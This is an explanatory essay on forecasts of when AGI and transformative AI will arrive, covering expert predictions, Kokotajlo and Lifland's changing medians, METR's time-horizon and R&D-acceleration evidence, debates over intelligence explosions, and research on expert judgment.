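| Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center | November 2026 | Much faster gains in capability | Probably within a year or two | Christiano |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Turing Award winner | November 2026 | AI more intelligent than people | Three to ten years | Television interview |
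| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | 2026 | AGI | Not this decade | His own article |
| Yann LeCun, Turing Award winner | January 2026 | Humanlike intelligence | Never from LLMs; no year | Remarks in Davos |
| François Chollet, creator of ARC-AGI | 2024 | AGI | Five to ten years lost; no year | Voss |
| Tim Dettmers, hardware researcher | December 2025 | AI progress in general | Stalls by 2027 | Voss |

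An average of these dates would not be informative, because the forecast column mixes a target, a complaint, a median and several ranges, and the rows refer to different levels of AI. Even the four most similar forecasts, from Altman, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Christiano, are about AI that does AI research. AI that does most human work might follow within months, as Kokotajlo expects, or take much longer.

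### From 2027 to 2030 and back again

A forecaster's changes of mind are easier to interpret than a single date, provided that the definition stays the same. Kokotajlo and Lifland have left an unusually full record of theirs, which the group lists in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a stricter standard than most people use. These are their median dates:

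| When they gave it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The dates in the last row are the January dates minus a year and a half, because *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave only the approximate size of the change. Kokotajlo's forecasts from before 2022 are less reliable. The group inferred his 2018 median of 2070 from a single probability, and his November 2020 date was for a "point of no return", which could come before or after AGI.

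In mid-2022 Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were 21 years apart. By April 2025 they were three years apart, almost entirely because Lifland had changed his. He attributes his changes mainly to faster progress than he had expected, but he thinks one of them, in mid-2024, came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 because Lifland and another colleague persuaded him with an argument. Persuading each other may have improved both men's forecasts, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. The same is true of agreement within the wider group. Mother Jones describes the AI safety community as a small world, in which Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, another of the researchers who sounded the alarm in November.

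Both men's dates moved later during 2025. Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 in January 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026. The passing of a year without AGI explains some of this change, as it did for Ana, but probably not most of it. He also thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*, the scenario he published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability.

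In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reversed direction again and brought forward their dates for an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had found that the length of coding task that AI could complete was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo also judged that AI would need to handle tasks of only one year, instead of three, to qualify, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him.

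By August the dates had moved slightly closer again, but the group had also changed what it was forecasting. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it acknowledged that it had never been clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and that some of its members had assumed no slowdown. From then on, all its dates assumed that development would go as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who thinks a slowdown is possible would therefore actually expect a later date than the one given. Some powerful people want a slowdown, including Amodei, who has published a second essay under the title *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with proposals for legislation, according to thezvi in *AI #197*.

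In August, Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that three methods of forecasting the automated coder gave him nearly the same answer. But he had supplied the inputs for all three himself, partly by guesswork. He and his co-authors tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers, but conceded that they might still have favoured ones that confirmed what they already believed.

The largest revision came in November, after a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

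The group decided that its model had been wrong. But when a model gives a result such a small chance, the result may be mistaken instead. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better evidence. She had also said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but that is the result of a simple calculation and not necessarily what she expects.

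When the group made its model match the 1.7 figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations, some based on other evidence such as Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. But Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as the biggest influence on their forecast, so a correction to it could move their dates back again. The writer Ramez Naam disputes forecasts of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He points to internal OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that the company's AI completes reliably grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts implied.

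### The headline that moved AGI to 2034

On October 12, 2026, four weeks before Kokotajlo and his co-authors announced their forecast for 2027, Voss wrote on the website Auton AI News that Kokotajlo had moved in the opposite direction. According to Voss, Kokotajlo had changed his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. Both dates are wrong, since Kokotajlo's median that January was December 2030 and his previous one was about 2030.

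The 2027 in the story comes from the title of *AI 2027*. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors published that scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median forecasts were later (2028 for Kokotajlo). Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers should think of it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance that events would move faster. He added that the team kept the year partly because changing it would have been annoying.

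Comparing a researcher's most likely year with their later median can make an unchanged forecast look like a delay. Ben, the invented researcher from earlier, has a most likely year before 2030 and a median of 2040. A reporter who printed the first figure one year and the second the next could announce that Ben had pushed back his AGI forecast by more than a decade, although he had not changed his mind.

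The 2034 date seems to come from Lifland's forecast of a different event. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model on a website that showed results based on Lifland's assumptions by default. The group complained that in January several newspapers presented these results as Kokotajlo's view. The story's other date, the "early 2030s" for AI that writes software by itself, matches Lifland's median of early 2032 rather than Kokotajlo's of late 2029.

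Earlier reports in TechCentral.ie and Capacity also gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* explained the delay much as Voss did months later. The text of Voss's article gives a date of around 2034 for superintelligence, but its headline gives 2034 for AGI. The two could arrive close together, but they are different forecasts, and Kokotajlo's date for AGI was already public.

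In January, the Guardian correctly reported that Kokotajlo now expected AI to take longer, in a story the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. His median forecast for AGI was about two and a half years later than it had been in April 2025, though the headlines made the change look like seven years. By October, even the direction of the change was out of date, because he had shortened his timelines in April and again in August. In a more recent interview in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, he gives superintelligence about a 50% chance of arriving by 2029.

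The AI Futures Project accepts part of the blame for the confusion in January. It had not given much prominence to its old medians or its new most likely years, so reporters who wanted to compare the same measure across the old and new forecasts had to search for the figures. It has since changed the website to display Kokotajlo's assumptions by default.

Its own headline in November was not much more careful. It ended with "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but the forecast was only that a superhuman AI researcher was likely that year if nobody slowed development substantially. At least one author put the chance of AI able to do all white-collar work by the end of 2027 below 50%. Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman researcher had moved from the end of 2028 to some point in 2027, but someone who saw only the October and November headlines would think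 he had moved his date by seven years in four weeks.

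## Which disagreements about AI itself lie behind the different dates?

Researchers who expect AGI in 2028 and those who expect it in 2045 have mostly seen the same models and test results. They disagree about what those models lack, how well test scores predict performance in real work, whether AI can keep speeding up its own development, and how quickly the economy would respond. A researcher's answer to one of these questions affects their answers to the others. For example, someone who thinks AI will soon do AI research has less reason to worry about what today's models lack, because later models may fix those gaps.

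### Are current methods enough?

Sceptics think LLMs lack something essential that more data and computing power won't supply. LeCun thinks they lack a world model. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), thinks they lack the ability to learn from experience. He argues that animals learn from the results of their actions throughout their lives, while an LLM learns mostly from human writing and then largely stops. Chollet is most concerned with generalisation, the ability to handle problems unlike any in the training data.

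If any of them is right, AI should be brilliant in some areas and surprisingly poor in others, however much companies scale it up. Users of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra describe something like this. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reports that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He adds that this fault had seemed to be gone. If earlier models no longer had it, OpenAI's training of Astra is a more likely cause than a permanent limit on LLMs.

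The opposite view is that AI lacks nothing essential. Scott Alexander argues in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, that AI is in a sense already intelligent enough for most office work, since it can answer quantum physics questions. It still gets confused, lacks initiative, misreads its situation and makes things up. He says his subjective impression is that these weaknesses are shrinking about as fast as scores on measurable tasks are rising.

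This side's best evidence comes from mathematics. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. A year earlier, a quarter of LEAP's experts had given AI a 30% chance or less of solving any of those problems by 2040. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. If the result holds up, Claude can't have copied the proof from its training data, because no one had proved the hypothesis before.

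But mathematics also suits current training methods unusually well. A company can give a model vast numbers of problems, check the answers automatically and reward the correct ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, this is much harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research. If an LLM proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would be strong evidence that LLMs can do more than repeat what they have read, but much weaker evidence that they can learn to run a hospital.

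Alexander takes seriously the possibility that AI progress will stall. AI might need to learn and remember on the job in a way that notes to itself can't replace. Progress might also slow near the top of the range of human ability, where there are fewer examples to learn from.

AI itself might also help to find whatever LLMs lack. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and he thinks it "totally wrong" that GPT-6 could already automate all office work. Yet Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 because he expects AI to improve AI. Kokotajlo likewise thinks that weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of data will disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research. LeCun's criticism therefore implies a late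 date only if LLMs are also too weak to help researchers find a replacement for LLMs.

### Do test results carry over to real work?

Many short timelines rely on a measure that METR calls the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI model and works out how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

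These two lengths can be far apart. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 16 hours or more, while the 80% horizon was about four hours, according to Naam. METR estimates horizons by assuming that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time task length doubles. If the horizons were exactly 16 and four hours, the odds would fall from 4:1 at four hours to 1:1 at 16, halving with each doubling. The model would then complete a third of 32-hour tasks, and it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

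The 16-hour figure was a lower limit because METR had too few long tasks to measure anything beyond it. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take people far longer, making it possible to measure longer horizons. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

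The November update also included work that requires judgment, and the models did badly at it. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who doubts that AI will transform society quickly, said he was not surprised.

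The AI companies' own records are more direct evidence about real work. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for faulty tools and for researchers who give the AI ambiguous or impossible tasks. The corresponding estimates based on METR's tests are about six hours and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

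Part of this gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled programmers in general, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. A working week on METR's scale could therefore be half a day for an OpenAI researcher. At a 50% success rate, that would nearly close the gap, because *Research acceleration* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October. At an 80% success rate, even a tenfold correction would leave the test-based estimates three or four times too long.

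A gap of constant size would only delay transformative AI. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or less than two years at METR's pace. Naam makes the more serious claim that the gap is widening at 80% success. OpenAI's results at lower success rates look different. In March its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of tasks they could complete at a similar rate had more than doubled in seven months, and may have doubled twice, which is roughly in line with METR's trend. The agents seem to be getting much better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones. Researchers may also have given them harder work as the models improved, so neither trend is exact.

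An AI agent's success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

This unreliability matters less when the work is easy to check. A 50% success rate is very useful if a program can immediately identify the correct half. But the work of OpenAI's agents can look finished and still need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, so researchers often have to supervise closely. Such AI can save researchers a lot of time, but the forecasts for 2027 require AI that can replace them.

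### Will AI research done by AI compound?

The shortest timelines depend on AI soon doing most AI research and on each improvement speeding up the next. Most critics accept that AI already helps researchers but doubt that this feedback is strong enough to keep going.

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI does all the research at a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, and takes six months to double its research ability. The next doubling needs 1.5 times as much work because the easy ideas have gone, but the AI now works twice as fast, so it finishes in 4.5 months. The following doublings take 3.4, 2.5 and 1.9 months, and progress keeps accelerating. Researchers call this a software-only singularity, because better software drives it without extra chips.

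Suppose instead that the shortage of chips holds the AI back. It has ideas twice as fast but must wait for experiments to run, so it gets only 1.4 times as much research done. The second doubling then takes 6.4 months, and each later one takes longer still. A modest change in one assumption therefore makes progress slow down instead of speeding up. Alexander calls the speed of this feedback one of the biggest unknowns in his own forecast, because nobody knows how progress behaves when there is far more talent than computing power.

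In *Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel and Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, debate whether AI that had reached human level could then make six years' worth of progress in one, a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to Claude Mythos. Patel suggests that the need for data from human experts, which he thinks is behind most of today's progress, could also slow AI down.

The main evidence that feedback has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which helped move Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts to 2027. Its central figure uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own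 development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which is presumably how Lifland and colleagues got their figure of 1.7 for AI alone.

The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer reduced the estimate to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. METR acknowledges in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace afterwards look fast.

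Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. METR's conclusion about training compute does not rule this out, since money also buys staff, data and computing power for experiments.

If AI were doubling the pace of research everywhere, OpenAI should see the effect too. On OpenAI's internal version of the index created by the research group Epoch AI, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives both figures. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, which gives little sign of a doubling, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates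 cover overlapping periods and may include different models.

In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below a factor of two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

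Individual researchers report much larger gains. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they are right, a twelvefold gain for one person can mean a small gain for the company. If AI does slightly more than half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process goes only twice as fast. Most of the remaining time is spent on work AI has not sped up, such as waiting for large training runs.

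A laboratory that works twice as fast is not yet in an intelligence explosion, which requires the speedup to keep growing. Published estimates of the speedup did rise during the autumn. Anthropic gave a figure of at least 1.5 in its report on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Its later report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer, unreleased models, Infobae reports. The rise may therefore reflect better data as well as a real change over a few weeks.

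METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis supporting it.

Christiano expects AI to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics. The comparison supports a short timeline only to the extent that researchers can check AI research the way they check a proof. A better training method produces a better score, but often only after an expensive experiment, and no quick test shows which experiment was worth running. Designing evaluations is also part of AI research, and METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that AI designed. If it stays hard to train AI to judge which experiments and evaluations are worthwhile, AI research will still depend on people, who will limit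 its speed.

### How quickly would capability change the economy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread much as electricity and the internet did. Inventing a capability takes less time than building useful products around it, and organisations then need still longer to change how they work. On this view, AI could pass every test researchers devise and still take decades to transform the economy.

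Alexander estimates this delay. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of existing by 2034. He then gives a 25% chance that it will take less than three years for AI to actually do half of those jobs, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. Medians don't add up exactly, but his forecasts suggest that AI will reach that point in the 2040s.

He starts with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. He expects AI to spread faster. A company that bought computers had to hire people to install and maintain them, whereas AGI could do much of that work itself and even train the staff. AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than computer makers' did at the same stage. Regulation is his strongest reason to expect a longer delay, though he notes that it has delayed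 Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years.

Alexander also expects AI to go from human level to clearly better than the greatest human experts in most fields within about four years, less than the ten years he allows for human-level AI to spread. Factories had decades to adapt to electricity, but if he is right, AI will become much more intelligent while people are still adapting to it. Past technologies would then be a poor guide to the later stages of this one. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that such rapid improvement is likely.

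OpenAI shows how quickly people can adopt AI when they face few obstacles. The median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the prices that outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 a day. At that rate, the median researcher would use $600,000 of AI over a year of 250 working days. But AI is easier to introduce at an AI laboratory than almost anywhere else, because the staff know the technology and don't need a hospital board or a financial regulator to approve each use.

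Customers elsewhere have responded less dramatically. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. One possible answer is slow adoption. Another is that the models behind the acceleration at Anthropic are still unreleased, so customers can't buy them. Customers may also care more about judgment and reliability than about the checkable tasks on which AI has improved most.

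Slow adoption would delay transformative AI, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion. A software-only singularity could happen inside a few companies, using chips they already own, before most employers had changed how they work.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil compare forecasts

In November 2026, Kokotajlo discussed these questions on Patel's podcast with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who used to help run Epoch AI. Erdil has been one of the best-informed advocates of long timelines. Patel called the opening part of Erdil's 2025 appearance on the podcast "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040.

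In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) found more agreement than expected between Kokotajlo and Erdil. They disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Erdil himself was slightly more sceptical, giving a 10% to 20% chance of a software-only singularity over the next three years, to late 2029.

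Erdil says the biggest difference between him and Kokotajlo is how much each believes in a software-only singularity, in which AI progress compounds through better software alone. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, with 2028 and 2029 as the next possibilities. He thinks it more likely than not that progress will then accelerate a lot.

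Disagreement about the second step, acceleration, could explain the whole gap by itself. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Kokotajlo gives full automation a 75% chance by the end of 2028, and a large acceleration a 70% chance if that happens. The chance of both is then 52.5%. If Erdil accepted the 75% but gave acceleration only a 27% chance, he would arrive at about 20%. He would also arrive at about 20% if he accepted the 70% but gave full automation only a 29% chance. Both cases fit the headline figures, but Erdil's own explanation is much closer to the first.

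The other disputes probably explain less of this gap. Whether test results carry over to real work affects the first step, which is how soon AI can automate research. The dispute about current methods also concerns that step, but Kokotajlo expects many of AI's missing abilities to arrive only after research speeds up, so his answer depends largely on compounding. The speed of adoption hardly matters to an explosion inside a few laboratories, but it may matter much more to Erdil's 2040 date for full automation.

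Erdil's forecast resembles that of Ben, the invented researcher who gave AGI a one-in-five chance by the end of 2030 and had a median of 2040. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that their probabilities don't differ hugely, and that even a 20% chance is high enough for society to need a serious plan. Their predictions for 2027 differ more clearly. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, according to Patel, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

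## What kind of expertise bears on when AI will transform the world?

No single profession studies all the questions Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about. A forecast of transformative AI has at least six parts, and different people know about each.

| What a forecaster needs to know | Who knows most about it | What they may know little about |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the next models will improve | Engineers and researchers who train large models | How other industries work |
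| Whether current methods have a ceiling | Learning theorists, who study what a system can learn from given data | What large models do in practice |
| What today's systems can really do | People who test them, such as METR's staff | Which new methods are coming |
| What human intelligence consists of | Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists | The engineering and cost of AI |
| How fast a technology spreads | Economists and historians of technology | Whether AI will break the usual pattern |
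| How to turn all this into a probability | Practised forecasters | The technical detail |

Human work belongs on the list because AGI and HLMI are defined by comparison with people, and AI researchers know some kinds of work much better than others. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that respondents to the 2016 ESPAI survey expected machines to be able to replace surgeons in 31 to 46 years, depending on where the respondents had studied, but AI researchers only in 80 to 124 years. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and the most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics. The respondents may be right, but they know the difficulties of their own work much better than those of a surgeon's.

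Deep knowledge of one part of a forecast can also do little to improve the final date. Suppose a forecaster's date for AGI is typically off by three years, and her estimate of how long AI then takes to spread is typically off by ten. If the two errors are independent, her date for transformative AI is typically off by √(3² + 10²), or about 10.4 years. Learning the exact date of AGI would reduce that error only to ten years.

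Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would reject those numbers, because superintelligence might make the delay short. Knowledge of AI research would then matter far more than knowledge of economic history. So people who disagree about timelines will often disagree about who the relevant experts are. Sarma and colleagues think forecasters rely on too few disciplines, and want econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to challenge the assumptions forecasters share.

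### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had catalogued errors of judgement, while another psychologist, Gary Klein, had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick decisions saved lives. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular, so that the signs an expert notices are reliably linked to particular outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Poker is regular in this sense even though a player can't know the next card, because the odds never change and the player can learn them over thousands of hands. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

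Debugging a training run meets both conditions fairly well. While a large model trains, engineers watch a measure of its errors, which should fall more or less smoothly. If it suddenly jumps, they know several common causes, such as a faulty chip, a batch of corrupt data or a setting that changes the model too much at each step. An engineer guesses the cause, restarts the run from a saved copy and may know within hours whether she was right. After a few hundred such episodes, her hunch about the next one deserves a lot of trust.

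Predicting next year's benchmark score only partly meets the conditions. Long-run progress in many technologies has been very regular even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, and Grace and colleagues noted similar trends in computer vision and game-playing. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that particular abilities can appear suddenly even while overall performance rises steadily. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Forecasters also have to wait a year for feedback, and they can't practise on the same benchmark for long. According to Sarma and colleagues, models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release.

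The Forecasting Research Institute included a task of this kind in its LEAP survey of spring 2026. It asked how long METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, would be by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3, so knowledge of AI hardly affected the answer. The groups differed much more about when the horizon would reach eight hours, with a median of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

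The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. They expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months. Growing from 3.4 hours to eight is about the same multiple, so a steady trend would reach eight hours around September 2027. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply, or they answered each question without thinking about the other. They got prompt feedback on the first answer. METR added Claude Mythos Preview while the survey was still open, and the model's horizon was already about what the panel had forecast for December.

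Forecasting when AGI will arrive meets neither condition. AGI has never arrived, so nobody has learned which signs come before it, and researchers have no resolved forecasts of it to learn from. They don't even seem to know how much they differ from one another. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, only 10% of respondents thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, although respondents' answers were often decades apart.

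Skill at easier forecasts, such as when AI will reach a particular milestone, may not carry over to forecasting human-level AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of AI researchers that found no significant correlation between when respondents expected human-level AI and when they expected particular milestones, such as a machine that writes a bestseller. A researcher could therefore be good at predicting milestones and have learned nothing from them about human-level AI. Kahneman and Klein used the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, often without noticing where their skill ends.

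Their conditions apply to hunches. An explicit argument about AGI, such as an extrapolation of computing power, can still be useful because other people can check it step by step. Without such an argument, a famous engineer's feeling that AGI is close or far away deserves little weight.

### Tetlock's political experts

Political forecasters also have few regular patterns to learn from and little prompt feedback, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested them for about two decades. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. More than half had doctorates. They gave probabilities for events in and outside their specialties, some a year or two away and others five or ten. Most questions had three possible outcomes, usually that something would stay the same, rise or fall. By 2003 Tetlock had collected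 about 82,000 probabilities, which he compared with what had happened.

Outcomes that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of those they called certain did not happen. On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave all three outcomes the same chance, and worse than crude rules that extended past trends. Specialists were no more accurate in their own areas than experts from other fields. Some knowledge helped, since undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did worse than either group, but more knowledge soon stopped improving accuracy.

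Doctorates and years of experience hardly predicted accuracy, but style of thinking did. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels to distinguish hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, from foxes, who draw on many theories and distrust them all. The foxes were more accurate than the hedgehogs, but less accurate than formal statistical models. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialties, where they knew enough to explain away awkward facts.

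This doesn't favour either camp on AI, since each can rest on a single theory. "More computing power always works" leads to short timelines, and "language models can't understand the world" leads to long ones.

Tetlock later looked for people who were reliably good at forecasting. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency that serves the American intelligence services, ran forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions on world affairs, and each year the project called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". About 70% of them stayed at the top the next year, whereas nearly all would have fallen back if they had merely been lucky. The project also randomly assigned volunteers to training and to teams. About an hour of training in probability made forecasts roughly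 10% more accurate, and teamwork also helped. Good forecasting is therefore partly a separate skill, which people can learn without becoming specialists in the subject.

It is unclear how far these results apply to AI. Grace and colleagues cite Tetlock's study as a reason to doubt their own respondents, but say that technical progress may be more regular than politics. Unlike most political scientists, AI researchers also help bring about the event they are forecasting. Some see results months before the public does.

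Superforecasters showed their skill mostly on tournament questions that were settled within a year, but AGI may be decades away, and the forecasts of Tetlock's early experts were close to chance by about five years out. Superforecasters also prefer to start from how often similar events have happened, and it is hard to say which events are similar to AGI. Tetlock's work is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts that rest on one theory, but it can't show whether superforecasters or AI researchers are better at forecasting AI. Finding that out requires comparing their scores on AI questions.

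### Do better credentials go with different dates?

If professional standing helped people predict AGI's arrival more accurately, one might expect eminent researchers to give noticeably different dates from everyone else. Three surveys make it possible to check whether they do.

| Survey | Citations | Time in the field | Academia or industry | Region of first degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | No significant effect | No significant effect | Not tested | Asia 30 years, North America 74 |
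| 2019 | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect | Wait about 38% shorter for Asia than for North America |
| 2023 | No significant effect | No significant effect | No separate figure | Asia 11 years earlier than all other regions combined |

The 2019 figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who write that the wait was 49% shorter, although the coefficient in their table works out to 38%. They ask anyone who cites these results to add that none of the significant ones would remain significant after correcting for the number of factors tested. Their regional gap would be weak evidence on its own, but the same gap appeared in 2016 and 2023.

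The lack of a significant effect in 2019 doesn't rule out a substantial difference between academics and other researchers. Academics expected a wait 19% longer, with a margin of error from 16% shorter to 69% longer. The comparison may also be too coarse, since a frontier laboratory and a bank's data team both count as industry. Field and colleagues found that academics and people at frontier laboratories were divided over explosive growth.

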